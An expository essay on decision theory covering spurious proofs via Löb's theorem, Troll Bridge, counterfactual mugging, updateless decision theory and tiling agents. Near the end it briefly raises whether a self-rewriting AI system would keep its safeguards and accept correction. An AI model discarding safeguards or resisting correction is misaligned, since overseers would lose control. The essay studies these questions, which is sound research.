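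Ellery Eells developed this defence in the 1980s. He argued that a common cause of this kind must influence a rational agent's choice through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are, her choice provides no further evidence about the cause. David Lewis objected that people don't always know their own motives, and that a theory of rational choice should cover those cases too. The lesion might also affect how the woman weighs her reasons, in which case her choice would still be evidence about the lesion even after she noticed the craving.

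Too much self-knowledge would cause a different problem. If the woman knew all her reasons and exactly how she would weigh them, she could predict her choice. Like the agent that was certain it would take $5 over $10, she would then have no conditional probabilities for evaluating the other act. The defence works only if the agent knows her motives but can't yet predict her choice.

### Proving the wrong thing about oneself

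A program that can read its own code may have enough information about itself to run into this problem. Demski and Garrabrant show that such a program can go wrong even if it doesn't use probabilities. Their example relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P.

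By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" can also prove P. If it could prove this conditional for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent system can therefore prove the conditional only for statements it can already prove, which is surprising because it seems harmless for a system to assume that whatever it proves is true.

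That choice between $5 and $10, the "five-and-ten problem", shows how this can affect a decision. The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount and taking the $10 leads to another. If it finds a proof in which the $5 comes out ahead, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

P: If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

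Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

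Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because of a statement that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Thinking longer doesn't help, since the proof contains no mistake. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so limited computing power doesn't automatically remove the problem.

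The agent could instead act on the first proof it finds of each option's payoff. In this simple problem, it would quickly find the correct payoffs and take the $10. But if a more complicated program determines the payoffs, the shortest proof may again be the spurious one.

Adding some uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and it expects a damaged agent to do badly. Because the probability of going right is above 0, the agent can calculate what to expect if it does. But if that expectation keeps it on the left, it never learns what a healthy agent would find on the right.

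People can make equally strange predictions without harm. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 might think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This gives her a bizarre reason to avoid the $5, but she still takes the $10.

### The troll under the bridge

One way to block spurious proofs is to prevent the agent from being certain of its own choice. Under the "chicken rule", an agent that assigns probability 0 to an act must immediately perform that act. If its reasoning is consistent, it can therefore never prove that it won't take the $10, and the argument in the five-and-ten problem fails.

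Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a problem in which the chicken rule itself causes trouble. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays put. If it crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the probabilistic version, a dumb reason means crossing only because the chicken rule requires it. The agent is certain of everything it can prove, and it compares expected utilities when the chicken rule doesn't apply.

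Suppose the agent can prove that it would lose 10 by crossing, and it crosses anyway. Staying is worth 0, so it can't have crossed because crossing looked better. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent does lose 10. This shows that if there is a proof that the agent would lose 10 by crossing, then it would lose 10 by crossing. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that it would lose 10 by crossing, so it stays.

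The agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit. It never weighs the small chance that its reasoning is inconsistent against the likely gain of 10, because it treats the explosion as certain if it crosses. An earlier version of the problem used an agent that acts only on what it can prove. Demski thinks that agent's refusal is understandable, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, but he still finds it odd that the agent is sure the bridge would explode.

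Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because the agent's only reason not to cross is that crossing would be a sign that something is wrong with it. Noticing a craving won't help this agent, because the suspected fault is in the reasoning it would have to use to check itself.

One reader thought the agent might be sane not to cross, since it can cross only after proving that its logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent logic could prove that. Demski replied that a chess player should work out where a move leads before she decides that only a madwoman would make it. Otherwise, she might avoid a good move just because she would think herself mad for making it.

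He still favours evaluating acts by conditional probabilities, as evidential decision theory does, because he thinks the alternative leads to sure losses. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he argues that someone whose expectations about an act differ from her expectations conditional on performing it will accept bets that are sure to lose. But he also calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning". If both points are right, an agent has to use conditional expectations to avoid losing bets, but using them can keep it from crossing a safe bridge.

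### Trying the other option

Another remedy is to force the agent to try each option occasionally, however bad it looks. If an agent in a repeated five-and-ten problem takes the $10 in a small random share of rounds, it will see that it gets $10. The agent must not be able to predict these trials, or it could treat them as special cases and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Learning by experiment works when an unexpected choice has the same result as a habitual one. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If the candidate steals only on rare, random occasions, the interviewer may not foresee it and may still hire him. If he makes a habit of stealing, the interviewer won't hire him. He would learn from his rare thefts that stealing benefits him, though it does so only because he doesn't yet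 steal habitually.

Bell and colleagues describe a similar problem with self-driving cars. A car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving might learn that careful driving is better, since other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. But if every car of that model drives carefully and people know it, they may cut in front of it more often. The cars' journeys then take longer than they did in the experiment.

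Forced trials don't solve Troll Bridge either. The troll can count a random trial as a dumb reason and blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. An agent that can reason about this version finds much the same proof as before and doesn't cross. Demski says that an agent using a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop once it found the proof. His argument is less secure than the simpler cases because he leaves out the details.

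An agent that learns only from rewards and doesn't look for proofs may do better. If it initially expects crossing to be good, it will cross deliberately, get a reward of 10 and keep crossing. If it starts out pessimistic, it will cross only during random trials, and each explosion will confirm its pessimism. So its success depends on its initial expectations, while the agent that looks for proofs stops crossing whatever it expected at first.

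### What learners settle on

Bell and colleagues study agents that learn from rewards alone. A value-based learner estimates how much each action earns, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects its estimates as rewards arrive. In the problems they study, rewards depend partly on the learner's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action.

They prove that if such a learner's policy settles down, it must settle on a ratifiable one. The result assumes that the learner keeps trying every action, that its estimates become accurate, and that it increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. If it settled on a policy that sometimes used an action worse than another available action, its estimates would eventually show the difference, and it would move away from that policy.

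In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the learner's probability of one-boxing. A full box is worth 10, and taking both boxes always adds 5. If p is the probability of one-boxing, the average reward is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is therefore to one-box every time, which earns 10. But a learner that usually one-boxes tries two-boxing now and then, and gets about 15 when it does. It concludes that two-boxing is better and does it more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, but two-boxing still earns 5 more than one-boxing, so the learner continues until it always takes both boxes and earns only 5.

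In Newcomb's problem, a learner that stops experimenting could settle on one-boxing, because it would never find out that two-boxing pays more in the short run. So the forced trials that correct the mistake in the five-and-ten problem lead to a worse policy here.

A ratifiable policy also isn't necessarily the best ratifiable policy. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent who uses the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing B is ratifiable, since neither player would gain by switching alone, but both would get twice as much if they always chose A.

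Some learners never settle on a policy. In the version of Death in Damascus with free travel, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the best-looking action in all but a shrinking share of trials can't settle on this policy, because it strongly favours one city at any given moment. Bell and colleagues found that learners which randomize more gradually often do settle. They tested these learners on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5, so the ratifiable policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. The learners reliably reached this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

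In another experiment, the learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copied its probabilities, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −10. The learner kept switching between moves, staying with each for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that it never settles.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* takes a different approach, in which the agent doesn't need to know what reward a rejected option would have given. In every round, the agent holds an auction among a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward the agent gets.

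A hypothesis that overestimates rewards loses wealth and can no longer outbid the others. The agent therefore pays every hypothesis a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, so it can be tested repeatedly. But the total paid out in each round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the agent's estimates can't exceed its actual rewards on average.

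Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this occasion, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its own program would face a contradiction. If it knew it would take the first option, the second would be worth 1, so it would take the second. If it knew it would take the second, the second would be worth 0, so it would take the first.

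The bidding scheme avoids the contradiction. A hypothesis that recommends the sure option and promises 0.5 always receives what it promises. One that recommends the other option and promises 1 receives nothing whenever it wins the bidding, and then has to save its allowance until it can bid more than 0.5 again. If it is first on the list, the total number of rounds played grows by roughly 65% between one win and the next, so its wins become very rare. The agent eventually takes the sure 0.5 in almost every round.

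In a repeated five-and-ten problem, a hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and promises a reward of $10 would also prove correct whenever the agent tested it, so the agent would learn to take the $10. At the Troll Bridge, the result would depend on whether the troll counted such a test as a dumb reason for crossing.

The paper also proves that these agents learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem. This is consistent with the result about value-based learners because the two results make different assumptions about what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues' predictor knows only the learner's probabilities, so a learner that usually one-boxes can occasionally two-box without his foreseeing it and collect both prizes. If he could also foresee these experiments, two-boxing would do badly whenever the learner tried it, and even a value-based learner would learn to one-box.

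In many learning theories, the agent instead aims to minimize regret, the difference between the reward it got and the reward its best option would have given. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, minimizing regret leads to a lower reward. An agent that always one-boxes gets 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because it would have gotten 1 by taking both boxes, while an agent that always two-boxes has no regret but gets only 0.25.

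The scheme requires the agent to have slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and they allow very different behaviour when two such agents interact. The agents can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which standard learning methods rule out, but they can also settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself.

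### An agent that predicts itself

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study an agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including the agent. When the agent acts, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, because the action is more likely in some universes than in others. It evaluates each possible action by updating as if it had already taken that action. This is a form of evidential decision theory.

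For example, suppose the agent is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent thinks there are two equally likely universes. In one, each player independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, with probability 0.1.

If the agent supposes that it cooperates, the cooperative universe becomes 90% likely, and the other player cooperates with probability (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. If it supposes that it defects, that probability falls to 0.18. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 and defecting is worth (0.18 × 3) + (0.82 × 1) = 1.36, so the agent cooperates. An agent that didn't treat its own action as evidence would give the other player a 50% chance of cooperating in either case, so it would value cooperation at 1 and defection at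 2.

This method requires the agent to give every action a probability above 0, even one it is almost sure it won't take. Meulemans and colleagues call this a "grain of uncertainty". The agent can meet this requirement by giving some probability to a universe in which everything happens at random. This prevents division by zero, but it doesn't ensure that the estimates are sensible. The agent's expectations about an action it never takes may depend entirely on universes it considers very unlikely.

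The agent's predictions of its own behaviour become accurate if its prior gives some probability to the universe it is in. This condition is unusually hard to meet because that universe contains the agent, so changing the prior can change what the agent does and therefore which universe the prior must include. Meulemans and colleagues construct classes of hypotheses broad enough to meet the condition, although their ideal agent is a theoretical model that no one could run as a program.

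Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only what follows from the choices the agent actually makes. Suppose the agent's prior is that taking the $10 would probably leave it with nothing. It takes the $5 every time and becomes very good at predicting that it will take the $5 and get $5, but it never learns what would have happened if it had taken the $10.

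## Why an agent that updates may wish it did not

The agent that always takes the $5 does badly because it has a poor estimate of what the $10 would bring. Other agents have accurate estimates throughout, update correctly on what they observe, and choose the act with the highest expected utility, but still do worse on average than if they had stuck to a plan made beforehand. This can't happen to the patient choosing between two medicines, because of how the value of his policy adds up.

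### When planning and updating agree

Write π for a policy and π(o) for the act it assigns to observation o. Suppose that the value of a policy under the prior is a sum with one term for each observation, and that each term depends only on the act the agent takes after that observation:

V(π) = Σ_o Σ_s P(s and o) × u(s, π(o)).

Here s stands for a possible state of the world, and u(s, a) is the utility of act a in that state. The agent can find the best policy by finding the best act for each observation separately, because changing one act leaves all the other terms as they were. Since P(s and o) equals P(o) × P(s | o), the term for o is

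P(o) × Σ_s P(s | o) × u(s, π(o)).

The sum in this expression is the expected utility of the act for someone who has conditionalized on o. As in Brown's proof, the factor P(o) does not affect which act is best. The best policy therefore assigns to each observation the act that a conditionalizer would choose after making it. For the patient, a positive result contributes 0.5 × 7.8 = 3.9 and a negative one 0.5 × 8 = 4, which add up to the 7.9 he calculated before the test.

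*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), the post that introduced updateless decision theory, gives an example in which planning reproduces Bayesian learning. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an agent states a probability that the next ball will be red and receives a score that rewards accuracy. Before the first draw, it picks a rule for making predictions from any sequence of past draws, choosing the one with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. The best rule predicts 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A conditionalizer would give the same numbers, but this agent never sets a probability to zero or rescales the rest.

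The formula for V(π) fails if the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would do after a different one. It also fails if the policy affects which observations the agent is likely to make. Both can happen when someone else predicts the agent's behaviour.

### Paying after the coin has landed

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A perfect predictor, usually called Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks a woman for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. She knows all this, and Omega always tells the truth.

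Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100) = $4,950 to her, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin lands tails and she updates on that, she assigns heads probability 0, so the possible $10,000 no longer adds to the expected value of paying. Paying now costs her $100 and brings her nothing, so she should refuse according to both causal and evidential decision theory.

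Here the payoff on heads depends on what she would do on tails. If she looks only at the tails term, she sees that paying loses her $50, which is half of $100. Paying also adds $5,000 to the heads term. *UDT1.01*, the first post in a series on making updateless decision theory computable, calls this a cross-branch effect.

If the woman had to decide whether to pay before hearing how the coin landed, paying would have the higher expected value on an evidential calculation. Hearing the result first therefore costs her $4,950 on average. Good's theorem that free information never hurts doesn't apply, because Omega's payment depends on how she would respond to the information.

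She might still pay after updating if she suspects that she is a simulation Omega is running to predict what the real woman would do. Such a simulation would also see tails and have to answer. If she thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that she is the simulation, and she cares about the real woman's money, paying has the higher expected value. The usual statement of the problem rules this out by stipulating that she knows she is real.

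### A full box in plain view

Unlike the coin flip in counterfactual mugging, what the woman sees in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes depends on her policy. The small box always contains $1,000. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if he predicts that she would leave the small box behind after seeing the large one full. She sees that the large box is full, and she can take both boxes or only the large one.

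Once she updates on seeing the million, the choice looks easy, because taking both boxes brings her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the evidential theory recommends taking one box because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Here she can already see the million, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and the evidential theory recommends taking both boxes, as the causal theory does.

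But people who would take both boxes rarely see the large box full. Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time, and everyone takes the $1,000 when the large box is empty. Someone who would take only the large box when it is full can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Someone who would take both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Taking both boxes when the large one is full gains $1,000, but being someone who would do so lowers the expected payoff by $979,010.

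### The driver who forgets

This kind of conflict can arise without a predictor. In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the problem of the absent-minded driver, who comes to two identical exits on his way home. The first leads to a bad neighbourhood, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

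Because the exits look the same, he can't plan to continue at one and turn at the other. He can only choose a probability p of continuing, which will apply at both. The plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. Under his plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he is there, continuing with probability p from now on is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4, he finds that his plan is worth 1.6 but continuing with probability 1/3 would be worth 1.8. He wants to change his plan, although he always knew that he would reach an exit.

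Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the conflict is only apparent. The driver decides only what to do at the exit he has reached, so he should hold fixed what he does at the other exit when he works out what his choice is worth. Suppose he expects to continue there with probability 2/3. Turning now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, because there is a 0.4 chance that this is the second exit, which leads home. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6. He gains nothing by departing from his plan, and 2/3 is the only probability for which this is true.

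The reply works for a driver who treats his choice at the other exit as beyond his control. An evidential driver may think that whatever probability he picks now, he also picks at the other exit. If he adjusts his estimate of where he is to match each p he considers, the best p is about 0.53, worth about 1.67, so he still wants to deviate from his plan. Whether updating causes trouble here therefore depends on the driver's decision theory.

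### Binding oneself in advance

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the discussion site where the theory developed, describes the conflict as dynamic inconsistency. A person is dynamically inconsistent if she would sometimes commit herself in advance to a different choice from the one she would make at the time. A familiar case is someone who plans in the evening to get up early but keeps turning off the alarm, because her preferences change as morning approaches. In counterfactual mugging, the woman wants money throughout and only her information changes, but she would still pay for a way to commit herself in advance.

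When the agent would commit herself to paying depends on her decision theory. Suppose Omega scans her brain, tosses the coin and then consults a simulation made from the scan. If she follows causal decision theory, she will commit before the scan, because her commitment will then affect the simulation. After the scan she will refuse to commit, even if Omega hasn't tossed the coin yet, because nothing she does can change the simulation. If she follows evidential decision theory, she will commit at any time before she learns the result of the toss, provided she sees her decision as evidence of what the simulation does.

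Evidential agents also have reason to bind themselves against a kind of blackmail, which *UDT1.01* illustrates with termites. A house has a 1% chance of an infestation that would cost its owner $10,000. Omega knows whether the termites are there and predicts how the owner would respond to a letter asking for $100. He sends the letter if there are termites and she would refuse, or if there are none and she would pay. An evidential owner who receives it reasons that the house is clean if she pays and infested if she refuses, so she pays. But an owner who would pay gets the letter whenever the house is clean, so she loses an average of $99 to Omega on top of the average $100 that termites cost every owner. Before any letter arrives, the evidential owner would therefore pay up to $99 to bind herself to refuse. A causal owner would refuse anyway, since paying has no effect on whether the house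 has termites.

An artificial agent might be able to bind itself by rewriting its own program, as the causal agent about to face its own copy had reason to do. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a causal agent that rewrites itself at time t will from then on follow whatever policy looks best at t by the causal theory's standards. It will cooperate with copies made after t, because the rewrite affects them, but defect against copies made before t.

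This leaves a permanent weakness. Suppose a researcher has a computer virus that would cost him and the agent $150 million each, and that the agent can disable by paying him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. He has a copy of the agent's original program and can use it to predict everything the agent will do, including any rewriting of itself. The agent now gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays. If it would do so, the researcher will foresee this and not release the virus.

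A causal agent doesn't take the chance. It reasons that the researcher's prediction comes from an old copy that nothing it does now can affect, so refusing to pay would only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. A causal agent that can improve itself therefore won't necessarily end up with a decision procedure that does well. To do so, it would have to recognize that the same computation produces both its own choice and the old copy's.

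### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Dai's theory includes that recognition and also removes the need for binding. An evidential agent that has observed o picks the act a with the highest value of

E(u | o, and I do a),

where E is an expected value and u is utility. The first version of Dai's theory, now known as UDT 1.0, leaves o out of the condition. The agent picks the act a with the highest value of

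E(u | my policy assigns a to o),

calculated with its prior. The observation still tells the agent which part of its policy it is filling in, but no possibility drops out because of it. In counterfactual mugging, the expected value given that the woman's policy is to pay on tails is $4,950, so she pays. A separate theory of Yudkowsky's, timeless decision theory, also takes account of predictions but keeps the observation. According to LessWrong, it asks what the agent would have committed itself to given everything it now knows, and so it refuses.

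Dai's own presentation is about programs. The agent is a program that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, which may run the agent's program in several places, for example once in the agent's body and once in Omega's prediction. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the rule exactly. The agent returns the Y with the highest value of

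EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

E is now a complete history of what the world programs do, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that this history would occur if the agent's program returned Y on input X. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works, because M must assign probabilities to the results of computations the agent hasn't carried out.

UDT 1.0 chooses one act at a time, and this can go wrong. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give an example in which an agent presses either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs in both rounds.

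Pressing green in both rounds is best. But suppose the agent's prior assigns only a 20% chance to pressing green in the other round, whatever it does in this one. Green then has an expected value of 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red has 0.8 × $5 = $4, so the agent presses red. The same reasoning leads it to press red in the other round, and it ends up with $5. Red has the higher expected value whenever the agent's probability of green in the other round is below one third. The problem arises because the agent can tell the rounds apart. If they looked identical to it, a single choice would cover both and it would press green.

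Dai published a correction in February 2010. Under UDT 1.1, the agent first finds the policy π with the highest value of

E(u | my whole policy is π),

and then does whatever π assigns to its observation. With the buttons, there are four policies. Two green presses are worth $10, two red presses $5, and the mixed policies nothing, so the agent presses green in both rounds regardless of what it expected of itself. *UDT1.01* compares the situation to a game between the versions of an agent that face different observations. They all want the same outcome, but under UDT 1.0 each picks its own move without agreeing on a joint plan, so they can settle on a combination that none of them can improve alone.

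Planning everything together takes a lot of computation. If an agent makes one of two observations in each of five rounds and has two possible acts each time, it can face 31 situations, counting the start. It then has 2³¹ policies to compare, which is more than two billion. With ten rounds, the number of policies has more than 300 digits. UDT 1.0 avoids this search, but it works only when the agent has no need to coordinate its choices across situations, or when its prior already leads it to expect that it will choose correctly.

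### Whether acts and policies need the same answer

This argument may not persuade the woman whose coin has landed tails. She knows she will get nothing for handing over $100. People like her would do better on average by paying, but that average includes the heads outcome, which didn't happen. Refusing saves her $100 and harms nobody.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz takes a similar view of the transparent boxes. He thinks it is rational to take both, because doing so guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. He grants that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with $1 million, while most people who rationally take both leave with $1,000.

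William MacAskill, in a critique of functional decision theory, suggests that decision theorists can assess both acts and kinds of person. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates. Demski reports that the philosopher Daniel Herrmann holds a similar view about updateless decision theory. Herrmann thinks it applies the evidential standard to policies instead of acts, so its answers differ because they are answers to a different question. Cole Wyeth goes further and treats the theory of actions and the theory of policies as separate fields.

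If they are right, the woman can consistently wish before the toss for a device that would make her pay, and refuse afterwards if she doesn't have one. But the principle behind refusal may be hard to confine to single acts. The simplest reason for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that nobody should choose an act if she knows that some particular alternative would leave her better off. In an argument Schwarz discusses in his post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and the causal theory violates it for sequences. Schwarz defends doing as well as one can in the decision at hand. In another post, Schwarz finds that an attractive form of the causal theory allows someone to rationally choose a plan even if she could not rationally carry out every step.

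One can also accept the updateless advice but deny that it comes from decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* attributes the advice to something like cooperation with one's past self. On this account, the woman pays on tails for the same sort of reason that people keep promises. This may be easier to accept for those who find the advice absurd as a way of pursuing one's own interests, but they can still ask why she should cooperate with a past self who knew less than she does.

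The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed a version of the updateless view in 2010, which he called cohesive decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should follow the complete strategy with the highest expected utility according to her initial credences, whether or not she could have bound herself to it. Meacham was responding to Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne, who had argued that it doesn't count against standard decision theory if it leads agents to disaster only because they can't bind themselves. Meacham showed that this defence has surprising consequences for other disputes in decision theory, and he suggested rejecting it. If he is right, the woman can't excuse her policy's poor results by pointing out that nobody offered her a commitment device. But someone who evaluates acts separately from strategies can still reply that the best act on tails may not be part of the best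 strategy.

The dispute is partly about which problems are fair tests. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, says that a problem is fair under updateless theories if payoffs depend only on how the agent would behave, including after observations it never makes. Under an updating theory of the same general kind, a problem is fair only if payoffs depend on how the agent behaves after the observations it actually makes. By that narrower standard, Omega treats the refuser unfairly when the coin lands heads, because he withholds $10,000 over a refusal she never had occasion to make.

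### Putting a decision procedure into a problem

Abram Demski has tried to show that acts and policies can't be separated so easily. He thinks the separation seems natural because decision theorists usually describe a problem by listing one person's beliefs and available acts at a single moment, without explaining how she could have come to be in that situation. Demski instead defines a decision problem as a process that takes in a decision procedure and produces a world, possibly with some randomness. The process can call the procedure several times, each time giving it beliefs and a set of acts. A theorist can then run different procedures through the same problem and compare their average results.

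Some decision procedures don't fit the problem as described. In the smoking lesion case, for example, a user of causal decision theory who knows how she chooses can't also believe that smoking is a sign of the lesion in people like her. Demski thinks it would be unfair to give an agent false beliefs and then blame its decision procedure for the outcome, so he looks for a condition that would rule out such cases and finds two candidates.

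The condition he calls observation calibration requires that each consultation come with an observation, and that the beliefs supplied match the true probabilities given that observation. If the observation never occurs in the world that results, the condition doesn't apply. The transparent-boxes problem meets this condition. Omega may ask the procedure what it would do on seeing the large box full, even when he has not filled it, as long as the beliefs he supplies are correct for worlds where the agent does see it full.

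The alternative, subjective-state calibration, requires the beliefs to be accurate across every occasion when the process supplies them, including Omega's hypothetical questions. An agent can then conclude only that it seems to see a full box, since Omega might be imagining the scene. Counterfactual mugging changes in the same way. Suppose Omega puts the tails question to the woman's procedure however the coin lands, for real on tails and in his imagination on heads. If the real and imagined questions count equally, facing the question is no evidence that the coin landed tails. Her credence in tails should stay at 0.5, and ordinary updating then favours paying.

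So the choice of condition affects whether updating looks like a mistake. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems. Essentially every problem that meets the subjective-state condition can be redescribed as an observation-calibrated one, but redescribing problems in the other direction seems to require limits on what predictors may do. He also dislikes having to decide how to count real and imagined consultations, but says he could be persuaded that the two conditions are equally general. If we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average results, an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging and take only one box in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

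MacAskill could accept that conditional and deny that average results settle which act is right. Demski therefore adds a point about what agents are. An agent makes many decisions with a shared purpose, and its parts generally don't work against each other, as a shark's skin and muscles both help it swim. Someone who would pay to restrain her later self is in conflict with herself, and Demski thinks good advice shouldn't produce such conflicts. Yet he allows an exception that could cover the woman who refuses. She may care about money only in the real world, so when she learns how the coin landed, she also learns which outcomes matter to her. Her earlier and later selves could then differ without either being mistaken. Demski says he hasn't fully worked this out, but if it succeeds, it permits her refusal, even though the rest of his argument counts against it.

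He also admits that although updateless decision theory identifies a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, no single procedure is best for all of them, because the answer depends on a prior that the problem doesn't supply. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging had been biased, with only a 0.5% chance of heads. A policy of paying would then gain $50 on average from heads and lose $99.50 from tails, so the woman should refuse. Her updated credence in heads is zero whether the coin was fair or biased, so she can't use it to decide whether to pay. Evidential decision theory needs only her present beliefs, and causal decision theory needs only those and some causal information.

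Demski thinks this drawback is minor for an agent that comes with a prior, as Bayesian agents usually do, but serious for one that may later acquire concepts its prior didn't cover. *UDT1.01* objects that the prior in UDT 1.1 has to contain a huge amount of information about the environment, with no explanation of where that information came from. Before observing anything, the agent must have probabilities for which predictors it will meet, how accurate they are, and how they will respond to every policy it could adopt.

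## Whether an updateless procedure would keep itself

Demski thinks that good advice shouldn't put a person in conflict with her later self, and updateless decision theory seems to meet this standard. The woman facing Omega pays on tails because she would have committed to paying beforehand, so she gains nothing by actually making the commitment. But this is only one case, and as far as Demski and colleagues knew, nobody had published a proof covering updateless agents in general before their paper of March 2025.

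### Trusting one's later decisions

An agent can be divided into "agent-moments", each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to change what the other does. A decision procedure tiles if an agent's earlier moments trust its later ones to keep using it, so that the procedure repeats over time like tiles across a floor. Trust depends on which changes are available. Someone might refuse a drug that made her reckless but accept one that kept her awake at the wheel.

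Causal decision theory fails the test, since a causal agent about to face its own copy would rewrite itself first. Both causal and evidential agents have trouble with threats. Suppose a country wants to deter an attack by promising to retaliate at great harm to itself. Once the attack has happened, retaliating brings no benefit, so a government that updates will not do it. If its enemies can work this out, it would want to bind itself in advance. An updateless government would retaliate anyway if doing so were part of the best policy under its prior.

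Having a trait is rarely enough to make an agent keep it. An honest agent that predicts consequences badly might conclude that it would do more good as a liar, and change itself into one. A proof that an agent would keep a trait therefore has to describe the agent's whole way of deciding, and everything the proof relies on has to persist too.

The definition also covers trust between separate agents, and Demski and colleagues have AI systems in mind. They want to know whether such a system would keep its safeguards if it could rewrite itself, when people can justifiably trust it, and whether it would let people correct it. They say the theorems are still far from yielding practical advice on these questions.

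### The Löbian obstacle

In a 2013 draft, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in agents that act only on proofs. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove the act is safe, and it is considering building a successor with the same rule and axioms. The parent can't foresee in detail the situations the successor will face, so it can't check the successor's acts one at a time. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

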